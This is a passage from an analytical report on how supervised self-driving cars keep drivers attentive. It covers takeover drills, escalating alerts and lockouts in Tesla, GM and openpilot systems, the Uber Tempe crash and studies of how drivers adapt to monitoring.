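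Manzey took a gloomier view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review written with Parasuraman, who had earlier tested returning the engine task to people in a simulated aircraft. They conclude that simple practice cannot overcome automation complacency, which affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following bad automated advice. This is compatible with the experiments, because simple practice with a reliable machine mostly teaches people that the machine is reliable. Practice with failures did reduce mistakes in Berlin, but 18 percent of the students who had it still overlooked the first fault that the automation missed.

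According to the same review, complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automation for a person's attention. The students in Berlin had minor tasks that came with the job, whereas a driver can be distracted by a phone, passengers and their own thoughts. No training session can recreate how tempting these distractions are on the two-hundredth trip.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

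Airport security has used something close to an unannounced drill for many years. X-ray machines can insert a picture of a fictional weapon into the scan of a real passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. The screener does not know which scans contain one. If the screener reports the weapon, the machine displays a message that it was fictional, and the screener then has to make sure that the bag itself holds nothing dangerous. The machine also notifies the screener of a miss if they do not report the weapon in time, and it records the result in both cases.

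This has most of the parts of a staged error: an event that looks real, a time limit, an explanation afterwards and a log. But it isn't dangerous, because a fictional gun on a screen cannot hurt anyone and the screener can stop the belt to look again. An airport can therefore insert fictional weapons far more often than a car could safely drift on purpose, and at the busiest times of day as well as the quietest.

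The results can measure a screener's performance, but only with plenty of data. In 2005 the psychologists Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether airports could use them to judge individual screeners, and recommended pooling many results for each person and using a large library of weapons representative of what screeners are meant to find. Some weapons are easier to recognize than others, and the same knife is harder to see edge-on or behind a laptop, so a screener with a poor score may simply have had harder pictures.

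A score based on only a few tests is imprecise. Suppose a screener would detect 80 percent of fictional weapons in the long run. After 100 of them, chance alone could move the measured score about 8 percentage points either way, using the usual 95 percent margin. A driver who got one drill every 500 miles would have 12 a year, and after 12 tests the margin would be about 23 points. A good driver and a mediocre one would often get the same score. Lane drifts also vary in difficulty with the speed of the drift, the width of the lane and the light, which adds to the uncertainty.

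Fictional weapons may also motivate screeners, who know that any bag could contain one and that a supervisor can see the results. This is hard to demonstrate because a rising score on fictional weapons could mean that screeners are more alert or that they have learned to recognize the pictures. To tell which, an airport would have to withhold the fictional weapons from some screeners and then test everyone with objects that none of them had seen before. Takeover drills raise the same problem if drivers learn what a staged drift feels like.

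Laboratory research gives a clearer reason to think that inserted targets could help. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare, which makes sense after looking through dozens of images and finding nothing.

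Some of these misses may have been mistaken button presses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff at Duke University repeated the search in 2007 but let people correct their previous answer, and the extra misses of rare targets largely disappeared. People had become so used to pressing the "nothing here" button that they pressed it before they could stop themselves. Wolfe's group later found that with more difficult images, closer to real luggage, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. A habit of doing nothing is dangerous for a driver whether or not the driver realizes the mistake a second later.

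Wolfe and colleagues investigated remedies in a longer series of experiments in 2007. They first established that when targets are rare, people want more evidence before reporting one, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. People had not become worse at telling a target from a harmless object. Several attempts to make them less reluctant to report targets failed.

The researchers found one approach that worked, which was to interrupt the search with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets became rare again and the feedback stopped, people kept the more suitable standard they had adopted during the burst.

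The group then tried this with 125 newly trained airport security officers, as part of the final evaluation of their training. The officers searched simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most one bag in twenty contained a threat, and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat, and the officers received feedback on every bag. In the fifth, threats were rare again, and the officers detected more of them than in the first three. Some of the improvement could be due to practice, because the block with frequent threats always came fourth. The fifth block followed directly, so the experiment does not show how long the benefit lasts.

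For driving, this suggests a schedule quite different from one drill every 50 miles. A driver might spend ten minutes a month in a simulator or on a closed road correcting one staged error after another, with an explanation each time, and then drive normally. This would avoid most of the risk of staging errors in traffic, and the driver would have no reason to suspect that a real error on the motorway was a test. Mole and colleagues in effect ran such a burst of practice, with a steering fault in every 15-second trial, but they did not then test the same drivers with rare faults.

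The result may not carry over to supervised driving. A screener has to look at every bag and press a button for each one, whereas a supervising driver can go an hour without doing anything. Drivers may therefore miss errors because they have stopped looking, rather than because they want too much evidence before acting. A burst would also make drivers more likely to intervene when nothing is wrong. An unneeded touch of the wheel is usually harmless, but unneeded hard braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Finally, a burst does not check whether drivers are attentive on an ordinary day, which was the main purpose of Templeton's staged errors.

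### The test driver at Tempe

The job most like supervising one's own self-driving car is that of the safety driver, or test driver, of a prototype. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber prototype struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

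The test driver had been looking at a personal phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its test drivers and lack of adequate measures against automation complacency.

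None of this suggests that the driver lacked skill or knowledge. The driver had completed Uber's training, and company policy prohibited using a phone at the wheel. Uber had a camera recording the driver, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Some months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two people to one, which the NTSB said made the weak oversight worse.

A staged error on an earlier shift might well have revealed that this driver was not watching the road, but reviewing the video would have revealed it too. Measuring attention does little good unless somebody acts on the result. After the crash, Uber went back to two people in each car and began to monitor their attention in real time.

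Templeton described how such crews work in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, an essay written after the crash. One person sits behind the wheel and watches the road constantly, while the other mostly watches the software. The second person can watch the road when the driver needs to look away briefly, and having company makes the job less boring. Templeton thought it wise to give people breaks from any monotonous task, even if only for seconds. He also expected cameras that track the driver's gaze to become common.

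He argued that a company should use road or simulator tests to estimate how often its test drivers miss something, whether one incident in 100 or one in 100,000. The company can combine that rate with how often the car needs help. By his figures, ordinary drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. Uber's cars reportedly needed help every 13 miles, and Google's at one point every 80,000.

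Suppose, as a worst case, that every missed incident leads to a crash of that kind. To match ordinary drivers, a crew could then miss only about one incident in 38,000 in a car that needs help every 13 miles, but one in six in a car that needs help every 80,000 miles. Many real incidents would end harmlessly, so the true requirement is less strict, particularly for the worse car. The better car's supervisor can be much less reliable but gets almost no practice. An owner who used the automation for 6,000 miles a year would see about one incident every 13 years.

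Templeton suggests that there may be a "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to make even professionals complacent but not good enough to drive without them. Cruise control is too limited to fall in this valley. Staged errors can help most with cars that do.

Companies can run takeover drills for test drivers under much better conditions than for customers. On a closed track, an instructor in the passenger seat can make the car swerve, brake for no reason or fail to react to a dummy in the road, and can stop the exercise if the trainee freezes. The trainee can also practice with several kinds of fault, which the Berlin experiments suggest is necessary. These sessions teach the takeover movements and the system's weak points. They are less likely to show how someone behaves in the sixth hour of a night shift, because a trainee on a test track expects faults. No published trial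 appears to compare how many real errors test drivers catch with and without this training.

In 2019 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of developers and carmakers organized by an affiliate of SAE International, published recommended practices for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. Selection and oversight address problems that training cannot. An employer can turn away applicants with poor driving records, limit the length of shifts and review what drivers do when they think nobody is watching.

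A car owner's circumstances differ in almost all these respects. A test driver is paid to watch the road, whereas an owner has paid for the automation, often hoping to have less to do. An employer can schedule breaks and send a tired driver home, but owners decide when to drive, including late at night after work. Few owners have a closed track to practise on or a trained colleague in the passenger seat, though a passenger may notice that the driver has fallen asleep.

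Failing a drill also has different consequences for test drivers and owners. A test driver who fails could lose their job, and a colleague can take over the shift. An owner usually has no substitute driver, and the company that sold them the car has less reason than an employer to be strict, because it wants to sell them another.

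## From first warning to lockout

Many supervised cars respond to an inattentive driver with an escalation ladder, a fixed sequence that starts with an attention reminder, moves through stronger alerts, and ends with a slowdown and a lockout. Owner's manuals and recordings of real drives show how these ladders work.

### A ladder as a series of states

The car is always in one state of the ladder. Each state has a trigger that starts it, a timer that limits how long it lasts, a signal to the driver and an exit. The table shows a simple ladder, with invented times, for a supervised car with a camera that tracks the driver's gaze.

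| State | Trigger | Timer | Signal | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Driver looks away from the road for 3 seconds | 4 seconds | Message and light near the driver's line of sight | Driver looks at the road |
| Warning | Driver ignores the reminder | 4 seconds | The same, plus a tone and seat vibration | Driver keeps looking at the road for 3 seconds |
| Slowdown | Driver ignores the warning | Until the driver takes over or the car stops | Continuous tone, hazard lights, braking | Driver steers or brakes |
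| Lockout | Slowdown ends | Rest of the drive, and at least 30 minutes | Message giving the reason and duration | Driver starts a new drive after the timer ends |
| Suspension | Driver fails too often over several weeks | 7 days | Message giving the end date | Driver requalifies |

At 30 m/s, a driver who looks away and never responds travels 330 m before the slowdown starts. Each stage is harder to end than the one before. A glance ends a reminder, but a slowdown ends only when the driver takes control or the car stops.

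The last two states of the ladder take earlier warnings into account. Without them, a driver can answer each alert, go back to a phone and repeat the cycle. Fortune's *Automakers Using Tech to Keep Drivers Alert Following Tesla Autopilot Crash* (2017) describes a similar pattern in the drive in which Joshua Brown died. During 37 minutes of the trip, he had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, usually for one to three seconds after a warning. Each touch counted as a response, and Autopilot kept running.

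### Why the alerts grow stronger

Warnings start gently because a loud alert can startle a driver into swerving or braking hard, and drivers resent frequent loud alerts. A silent message is enough for someone who is watching the road and has only let go of the wheel, but someone looking at a phone won't see it.

A silent message can also draw the driver's eyes away from the road. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, recorded 14 people who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car showed its reminders on a screen in the middle of the dashboard. Drivers looked at the road about 77 percent of the time in the ten seconds before a purely visual reminder and 56 percent of the time during it, while the share of time they spent looking at the screen rose from 12 to 32 percent.

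Drivers can hear a tone wherever they are looking, and those who miss it because of music or poor hearing can feel the seat vibrate. Mueller and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to respond when an alert engages several senses at once.

### Why the car should slow down first

If the driver ignores its alerts, the car has to keep steering while it slows down, and refuse further use only when the driver has control or the car has stopped. If it switched off immediately, nobody would be steering. A car travelling at 30 m/s and pointing one degree away from the lane's direction moves sideways at about 0.5 m/s, so with 0.85 m to spare it reaches the line in 1.6 seconds.

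Slowing down makes any crash less severe, since halving the speed removes three-quarters of the car's kinetic energy. It also gets the attention of drivers who have learned to ignore alerts. Some cars also place an emergency call, which helps if the driver is ill.

The slowdown also gives the driver more time. Koopman warns that a supervisor who has mentally tuned out can need tens of seconds to understand the situation again, while a drive can go from normal to fatal in five or ten seconds. In the Leeds simulator, drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle. A driver just woken by the alarm will probably steer badly for a while, and will do less damage at 15 m/s than at 30.

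Stopping is also dangerous, because a stationary car in a motorway lane is an obstacle. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 15 seconds and 225 m. This gives following drivers some warning, and hazard lights give them more. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer if the software can change lanes reliably without a supervisor, but a driver who has ignored every alert cannot check that the lane is clear.

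### Autopilot's ladder in a 2020 Model 3

Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (a US non-profit) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used video and vehicle data to document how Autopilot escalated its warnings. The cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, which inferred hand contact from turning force on the steering wheel and did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor drivers.

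| Stage | Display | Sound | What the car does | Duration in sequences that went beyond stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a message asking for slight turning force, flashing blue light | None | Keeps driving | 13.2 s on average, 15.3 s at most |
| 2 | Icon turns red, light flashes faster | One short tone | Keeps driving | 3.0 s on average, 10.2 s at most |
| 3 | Red icon, light flashes faster still | Two short tones | Keeps driving | Measured with stage 4 |
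| 4 | Large red icon in the centre, message that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out | 8.9 s on average for stages 3 and 4, 19.8 s at most |

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alert sequences. In 98 percent of them, the driver responded during stage 1, after about three seconds on average. Another 72 sequences went past stage 1, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

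In three sequences, the car went straight from the silent reminder to slowing and lockout, and some stages ended well before their usual limit. Mueller and colleagues say the timing depends on the traffic and what the driver is doing, but Tesla does not publish the rule. Skipping stages makes sense if the car detects that danger is close, but a driver who has always heard two warnings before a lockout may reasonably think the car is faulty if it gives none.

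More often, the first stage was long. A driver looking at a phone could travel 450 m at 30 m/s during a silent 15-second reminder.

The trigger was also a poor measure of whether the driver's hands were on the wheel. In 52 percent of the stage 1 sequences with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel before the reminder appeared. The driver also had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences in which the hands were visible. A hand resting on the wheel may not turn it enough for the sensor to detect. The action that ended the alert was no better a measure, since a driver could roll a button on the steering wheel or nudge the wheel with a knee.

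### Tesla's current rules

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model Y owner's manual, describes the sequence of warnings and penalties as of July 2026. The cabin camera monitors the driver, and the car shows a warning if the driver repeatedly looks away or holds a phone. If the camera can't see the driver's hands and arms clearly, the car periodically prompts the driver to apply slight force to the wheel. A driver who ignores the escalating warnings loses the automation for the rest of the drive. If that driver still does not steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, switches on its hazard lights and pulls over.

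Tesla calls each such lockout a strikeout. Five strikeouts lead to a week-long suspension of the automation, and strikeouts by anyone who drives the car count towards the five. One strikeout expires after 3.5 days without another. During a suspension, the driver can still use cruise control, and the car's safety features stay on. Tesla may permanently disable the automation in a car if its driver uses a device to defeat the monitoring.

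Cars that rely on the steering wheel sensor have a stricter limit. In August 2026, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* for Model S cars built from 2012 to 2020 set the limit at three strikeouts. Those cars slow to a complete stop, whereas the newer ones pull over. According to Digital Trends, the highway patrol has not released the model or software version of the car that crashed at Fairfield, so it is unclear which rules applied to its driver.

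These limits have changed several times. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *Pay Attention! Tesla’s Autopilot Will Lock Out Lackadaisical Drivers* reported that Tesla would be stricter than Mercedes and Nissan, whose systems switched off after an ignored warning but let the driver switch them straight back on. The table shows the changes that followed. Its sources are Fortune for 2016, Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension* for 2021, InsideEVs for the two-week rule, and Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025) for the change in how long strikes last.

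| Date or software version | What Tesla counted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Three ignored audible warnings in an hour | No Autopilot until the driver parks |
| 2021 (test version 10.6) | Three forced lockouts | Full Self-Driving stops operating |
| Version 2022.44.30.5 | Five forced lockouts | Two-week suspension |
| September 2025 (version 2025.32) | Five strikeouts, or three without a cabin camera | Each strikeout expires after 3.5 days, down from 7 |
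| July and August 2026 | Five strikeouts (Model Y), three (older Model S) | One-week suspension |

Since 2022, Tesla has lightened the penalty by shortening the suspension and letting drivers clear their records faster. TeslaMagz's *Tesla Autopilot Strike* reports that Tesla sped up the expiry of strikes because some people were switching the automation off to use their phones without risking a strikeout. The site is not a strong source for Tesla's motives, but the problem is plausible for any system of escalating warnings that monitors drivers only while the automation is on.

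Tesla changed its attention monitoring in November 2026, when version 15 of Full Self-Driving began reaching customers in its early-access programme. According to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, the new version monitors attention less strictly in the higher-speed driving profiles, and its camera can monitor more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* reports that a wider release is due in December.

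The extension to hats and sunglasses closes a gap. The July manual already said the camera works when the driver wears sunglasses, but the release notes imply it did not always do so. The relaxation in faster profiles is harder to defend. A driver who looks away for five seconds travels 134 m at 60 mph and 179 m at 80 mph, so a ladder adjusted for speed would allow shorter glances at higher speeds. Tesla may believe its better software makes up for this. It claims a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but Nedelea notes in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla gives no baseline.

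Tesla has also introduced a feature that is close to the opposite of a lockout. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) describes software, released that September, that switches Full Self-Driving on by itself in some emergencies. It can do this when the driver seems inattentive, for example when they are reaching into the back seat. Once the danger has passed, the car chimes to hand control back. A carmaker with both functions must decide whether a suspended driver keeps this protection. There is a good case for keeping it, because the feature acts when a driver is inattentive, so a record of inattention is no reason to remove it.

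### GM, Ford and openpilot

GM delayed its hands-free system, Super Cruise, to add driver monitoring before it went on sale in 2017. According to Fortune, the original version used a camera with infrared lights to track the driver's head and work out where they were looking. If the driver did not respond to a first prompt, the car escalated through a light bar on the steering wheel, visual indicators, seat vibration and sound, then brought itself to a controlled stop. Audi's simpler system at the time, for speeds up to 40 mph, required the driver to touch the wheel every 15 seconds.

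That description covers the order of GM's alerts at launch, but not the timers or lockout limits in new GM cars. Ford's BlueCruise, launched in 2021, also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways while a camera tracks their eyes and head. Hands-free systems like these have to rely mainly on gaze to trigger alerts, because a sensor in the wheel would constantly register the driver as absent.

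Openpilot is free software that adds lane centring and adaptive cruise control to more than 325 car models from Toyota, Hyundai, Honda and other makers. Anyone who can read code can inspect its rules. The project's documentation page, *Safety*, calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient" for safe use.

An April 2025 test file hosted by the software company Qodo shows how openpilot escalates its warnings. The software keeps separate timers for a driver it can see is distracted and a driver it cannot see. For each timer, one setting determines when a red alert starts, and another determines how long before that an orange alert starts. In a hypothetical case where the red alert is set for 12 seconds and the orange alert for 5 seconds earlier, the orange alert would start after 7 seconds.

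Counting back from the red alert is sensible because drivers still get the same final warning if the developers shorten the total time. Autopilot drivers, by contrast, sometimes went straight from a silent reminder to a lockout. Earlier versions of openpilot also refused to re-engage after repeated red alerts until the driver restarted the car. The developers can change the exact limits with any release. Because the code is public, outsiders can check those limits, but a driver who dislikes them can also install an altered copy.

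### Choices in counting failures

The most important choice is which events count as failures. In Mueller and colleagues' study, Autopilot gave a first-stage reminder about once every three miles, often when the driver was already holding the wheel, so a rule that counted these reminders would suspend nearly everyone. Per 1,000 miles, alerts reached the audible stages about six times and lockouts occurred about 1.3 times. Tesla counts only lockouts, which leaves out drivers who let every alert reach the last tone before they respond.

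Taking over voluntarily should never count toward a lockout, and Tesla's manual says it doesn't. A driver who feared a penalty for taking over might hesitate when the car made a mistake.

Old failures should expire, since people can improve, but Tesla's rule has a gap if the manual's wording is exact. A driver who gets one strikeout every four days clears each one before the next, and could collect about 90 in a year without a suspension. Under the earlier seven-day rule, the same driver would have reached five strikeouts 16 days after the first.

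Part of the problem is that Tesla clears a driver's failures after a period of time, regardless of how much the driver uses the automation. Someone who uses it only for one long trip each Saturday can be locked out every week and still start each trip with a clean record. If failures instead expired after a certain distance driven under supervised automation, a driver would have to supervise well to clear them.

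Tesla counts strikeouts by car, so its rule has the problem with borrowed cars that Templeton foresaw, but a driver cannot escape a suspension by pretending to be someone else. Penalizing the driver instead is fairer, and the Model Y already stores some settings by driver. But a driver can easily choose another person's profile on a screen, so the car would need to recognize the driver by a phone, a personal key like the one Templeton proposed, or a face. Recognizing faces raises privacy concerns, and two people can swap phones. A workable compromise is to record failures against the driver when the car can reliably identify who is driving, and against the car otherwise.

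A lockout that lasts for the rest of the drive is a severe penalty at the start of a four-hour trip and almost none two minutes from home. If parking ends the drive, a driver may also be able to end the lockout by stopping for a few seconds at a service area. A minimum lockout time prevents this. The lockout message also needs careful wording, because Mueller and colleagues report that many owners misunderstand lockouts, including owners whose cars have them.

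A week's suspension costs a US subscriber only about $23, based on the $99 monthly price that Digital Trends gives for Full Self-Driving. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man’s Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* reports that an owner was angry about losing the function for five days while still paying for it. Pausing the subscription would remove that complaint and keep the company from earning money while it withholds the service. The inconvenience can matter more than the price, especially to older owners who have come to rely on the automation. One complained online that he could not use it to take his injured wife to hospital.

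Tesla's manual describes no appeal or test for regaining access, only a wait, which doesn't teach the driver what went wrong. An appeal is worth offering because monitoring makes mistakes, such as issuing reminders to drivers who were holding the wheel. A human reviewer would need a record, such as a few seconds of video and the steering data, and the driver should be able to see it too.

### A ladder that includes drills

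The following invented design combines takeover drills with a ladder, using the timers from the first table and a staged lane drift every 50 miles on average. It adds points for events that suggest poor supervision:

| Event | Immediate consequence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Driver answers a reminder before the tone | None | 0 |
| Driver lets an alert reach the warning stage | None the first two times in a drive; lockout the third time | 0, then 1 for the lockout |
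| Driver fails a drill | Alert and explanation; lockout after a second failure in the same drive | 1, but no more than one a day |
| Car has to slow down | Lockout | 2 |

Each point expires after 1,000 miles of supervised automation. A driver who reaches five points gets a seven-day suspension.

Isolated warnings carry no points because the average driver in the Model 3 study had about six audible alerts per 1,000 miles and would soon have lost access if each one counted. About 20 drills fit in 1,000 miles, so the five-point limit matches the earlier five-failure rule. The daily limit allows for evenings when a driver is tired.

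Ana, a hypothetical driver, uses the automation for 40 miles a day, five days a week. On her first Monday she studies the map for four seconds, looks up when she sees a reminder, and gets no points.

On Thursday, at mile 150, the car drifts towards an empty shoulder. Ana sees it but waits for the car to correct itself. The car steers back and sounds an alert. A message explains that she should have acted, and she now has one point.

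The next Tuesday, at mile 260, she is answering messages. Three times she looks up only after the tone, and after the third the car announces a lockout. It doesn't need to slow down, because she is now watching the road. It keeps steering until she has hold of the wheel, then hands over control, and she now has two points.

In the third week, Ana drives home late on Friday and misses a drift at mile 570, which gives her a third point. She misses another at mile 585. The daily limit on points prevents a fourth, but the car locks her out of self-driving for the rest of the drive and suggests a break. Emergency braking and lane-departure warnings stay on because she now has to drive home tired.

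Over the weekend her brother borrows the car and lets it slow down on the motorway. The car recognizes his phone and assigns the two points to him.

On Wednesday of the fourth week, at mile 700, Ana is watching a video. She ignores the reminder for four seconds and the warning for another four. The car begins to brake at 2 m/s², and three seconds later she takes the wheel. By then the car has slowed from 30 to 24 m/s and travelled about 410 m since she looked away. The lapse takes her from three points to five, and the suspension begins when she parks.

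Ana appeals her first failed drill, arguing that she was watching the road. The log shows that she was, but also that she did not steer before the car recovered, so the point stands. If the log had shown her starting to steer just below the sensor's threshold, the company would have removed the point and ended the suspension, because she would have been back at four points.

After seven days, Ana requalifies. While parked, she watches a recording of each failure. Then, on a quiet road, the car announces a drift and she corrects it. Her record restarts at zero, but for the next 500 miles the car stages a drift every 25 miles on average. That gives it 20 results in two and a half weeks instead of five. If Ana is now attentive, she is very unlikely to fail five of the 20 drills. If she still fails 40 percent, as the inattentive drivers in the earlier example did, she will probably lose access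 again.

Under Tesla's July 2026 rule, Ana would have received one or two strikeouts for the same month of driving. The first would have expired long before any second, and she would not have come close to a suspension. Her missed drifts would not have counted, because the car would not have staged them.

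## What withdrawing automation does to behaviour and risk

A lockout can make driving safer in two ways. Drivers may supervise better because they want to keep the automation, and those who supervise badly enough may be safer driving by hand. Some evidence suggests that lockouts change behaviour, though not always in the way designers want. Whether bad supervisors are safer driving by hand depends on how often the software makes mistakes, how many of those mistakes they miss and how well they drive.

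### A month with Autopilot

The closest look at how drivers adapt to lockouts is the Model 3 study by Mueller and colleagues, which also measured the stages of Autopilot's alert escalation. The 14 drivers had never used supervised automation, and each received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. The table breaks down their 3,858 alert sequences by week.

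| Week | Initial alerts that went no further | Per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts | Per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 262 | 38 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 866 | 284 | 17 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 328 | 8 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 331 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the number of initial alerts rose by 39 percent and the number of escalated alerts fell by 76 percent. Per 1,000 miles, initial alerts rose by 26 percent and escalated alerts fell by 64 percent, according to a statistical model that allows for differences between drivers. The fall in that rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 83 percent.

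Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the alerts and used the gaps, which the researchers call "windows of opportunity". Early on, drivers sometimes stopped supervising the car long enough for the tones to start. Later they took shorter but more frequent breaks, and ended each one before the alerts grew louder.

Behaviour around the initial alerts fits this reading. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent doing something unrelated to driving. They also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

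These drivers were getting better at meeting Autopilot's attention requirements while supervising it less well, at least around the alerts. The effect on safety is unclear. Five three-second glances at a phone are probably less dangerous than one of 15 seconds, because a hazard has less time to develop unseen. But *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), points out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them has little value.

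The steering wheel sensor makes the alerts harder to interpret, because about half of the initial alerts came when drivers already had a hand on the wheel. That share fell from 80 percent in the first week to 43 percent in the fourth, so by then most initial alerts went to drivers who were breaking the hands-on rule.

This also suggests a more mundane explanation for the fall in escalated alerts. New drivers may have been holding the wheel and seen the message, but not known how hard to turn. Once they learned this, fewer alerts would escalate even if nobody paid more attention or worried about a lockout.

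### The driver with twelve lockouts

Mueller and colleagues regard the slowdown and lockout as effective deterrents because lockouts became rarer each week. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Another driver had two, two others had one each, and the remaining ten had none. The fall from nine lockouts to one therefore mostly reflects one driver's behaviour. That driver responded faster to the alerts as the month went on, but had another 11 lockouts after first losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip.

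Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during a lockout, and two of them once did so within two seconds. They may have missed or not understood the message. A driver who thinks the car has a fault will learn little from the lockout.

The study had no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from the lockouts, the alerts, the slowdown or drivers' growing familiarity with the car. Tesla also updated the software during the study, and the 14 cars ran 12 versions between them. To isolate the effect of lockouts, researchers would need to give some drivers a car that sounds the same alerts and slows down in the same way but lets them switch the automation straight back on.

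The study is also too small to show whether lockouts prevent crashes. Its 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles together. Templeton puts the rate for ordinary drivers at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which would give the group about a one in 40 chance of a single crash over that distance. The researchers would need a sample hundreds of times larger to detect a difference.

### Earlier evidence on reminders

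In a companion study that IIHS describes, 29 people each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's supervised automation, Pilot Assist, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than off, whether they used the system often or rarely.

Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Drivers in the two earlier groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. Drivers in the last group, who drove after Volvo had changed the attention reminders, were distracted for more than 30 percent of the time they used the system, with little change over the month. This high rate doesn't prove the new reminders failed, because by then the researchers were recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways.

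An even smaller study, of ten Volvo drivers, found a similar trend. After a month with Pilot Assist, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). They were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

If automation encourages drivers to use their phones, locking them out of it should reduce phone use. But some drivers may switch the automation on because they already want to eat or send a message, and a lockout could leave them doing so while steering.

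The US government funded research on reminders well before these studies. In an experiment that Blanco and colleagues reported in 2015, 56 people spent three one-hour sessions on a test track in a prototype Level 2 car. An experimenter gave them tasks such as writing emails on a tablet. The car reminded people in one group after they had looked away from the road for two seconds, and those in another after seven seconds. The third group got no reminders. Each reminder began with a light, then added seat vibration after five seconds and sound after another five.

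Drivers with the two-second reminders watched the road most over the whole experiment. Drivers with the seven-second reminders paid more attention after each one, and this effect lasted across the sessions, but the reminders came only after they had neglected the road for a long time. This supports starting reminders early, although some drivers ignored the light and waited for the seat to vibrate.

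The car also drifted out of its lane while drivers were busy with a task. The experimenter had to tell 23 of 49 drivers to take over when the car gave no warning, compared with 1 of 54 when it did. Unwarned drivers who took over without being told needed 4.4 seconds on average. The experiment had no lockouts, so it doesn't show whether the threat of losing the automation would have made drivers notice sooner.

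### Deterrence and removal

Lockouts could improve the behaviour even of drivers who are never locked out, because people who like the automation have a good reason to avoid losing it, as Templeton expected. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which many regular users of supervised automation found attention reminders only mildly annoying but lockouts and similar measures far more unpleasant.

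But drivers will look for the easiest way to avoid a lockout. If the car measures force on the steering wheel, they can nudge it every so often. If it tracks gaze, they can look at the road while thinking about something else, as many in the Leeds simulator may have done. If it stages errors at unpredictable times, the easiest way to avoid a lockout may be to watch for errors. This is the best reason to combine lockouts with takeover drills, although no experiment has tested the combination.

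Suspensions can also remove the drivers who supervise worst. In the Model 3 study, one of the 14 drivers accounted for three-quarters of the lockouts. If bad supervision is usually this concentrated, a company could prevent much of it by suspending a few people. The weekly totals imply that this driver had at least five lockouts in the first week, which would probably have led to a suspension that week under Tesla's current limit of five.

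The most serious risk of locking drivers out of the automation is that someone who was too tired or distracted to supervise now has to steer. A driver with an urgent message to answer may answer it anyway. Some may switch the automation off before picking up the phone, as TeslaMagz reports Tesla owners have done to avoid strikeouts. The penalty then leads to distracted driving without automation, the combination it should prevent.

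Resentment can also spread to features that prevent crashes. Mueller warns in *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for IIHS, that drivers may disable systems they distrust or find annoying. Observers who checked more than 2,000 cars at US dealerships in 2023 found emergency braking switched on in 93 percent. Among cars that could warn of a lane departure but not steer back, only 57 percent had the warning on.

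Australian drivers seem less tolerant. In research by the insurer IAG, 60 percent of drivers disabled safety systems (Hines, 2026, *New IAG study*). The two results are hard to compare, because someone can disable a lane warning and leave emergency braking on. Still, they suggest a company should keep penalties for poor supervision clearly separate from emergency features, so that an angry driver has no reason to turn those features off too.

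Some drivers also try to defeat the sensors that monitor them. A harsher penalty gives them more reason to try, so a rise in clean records may be partly due to better cheating.

### When withdrawal prevents crashes

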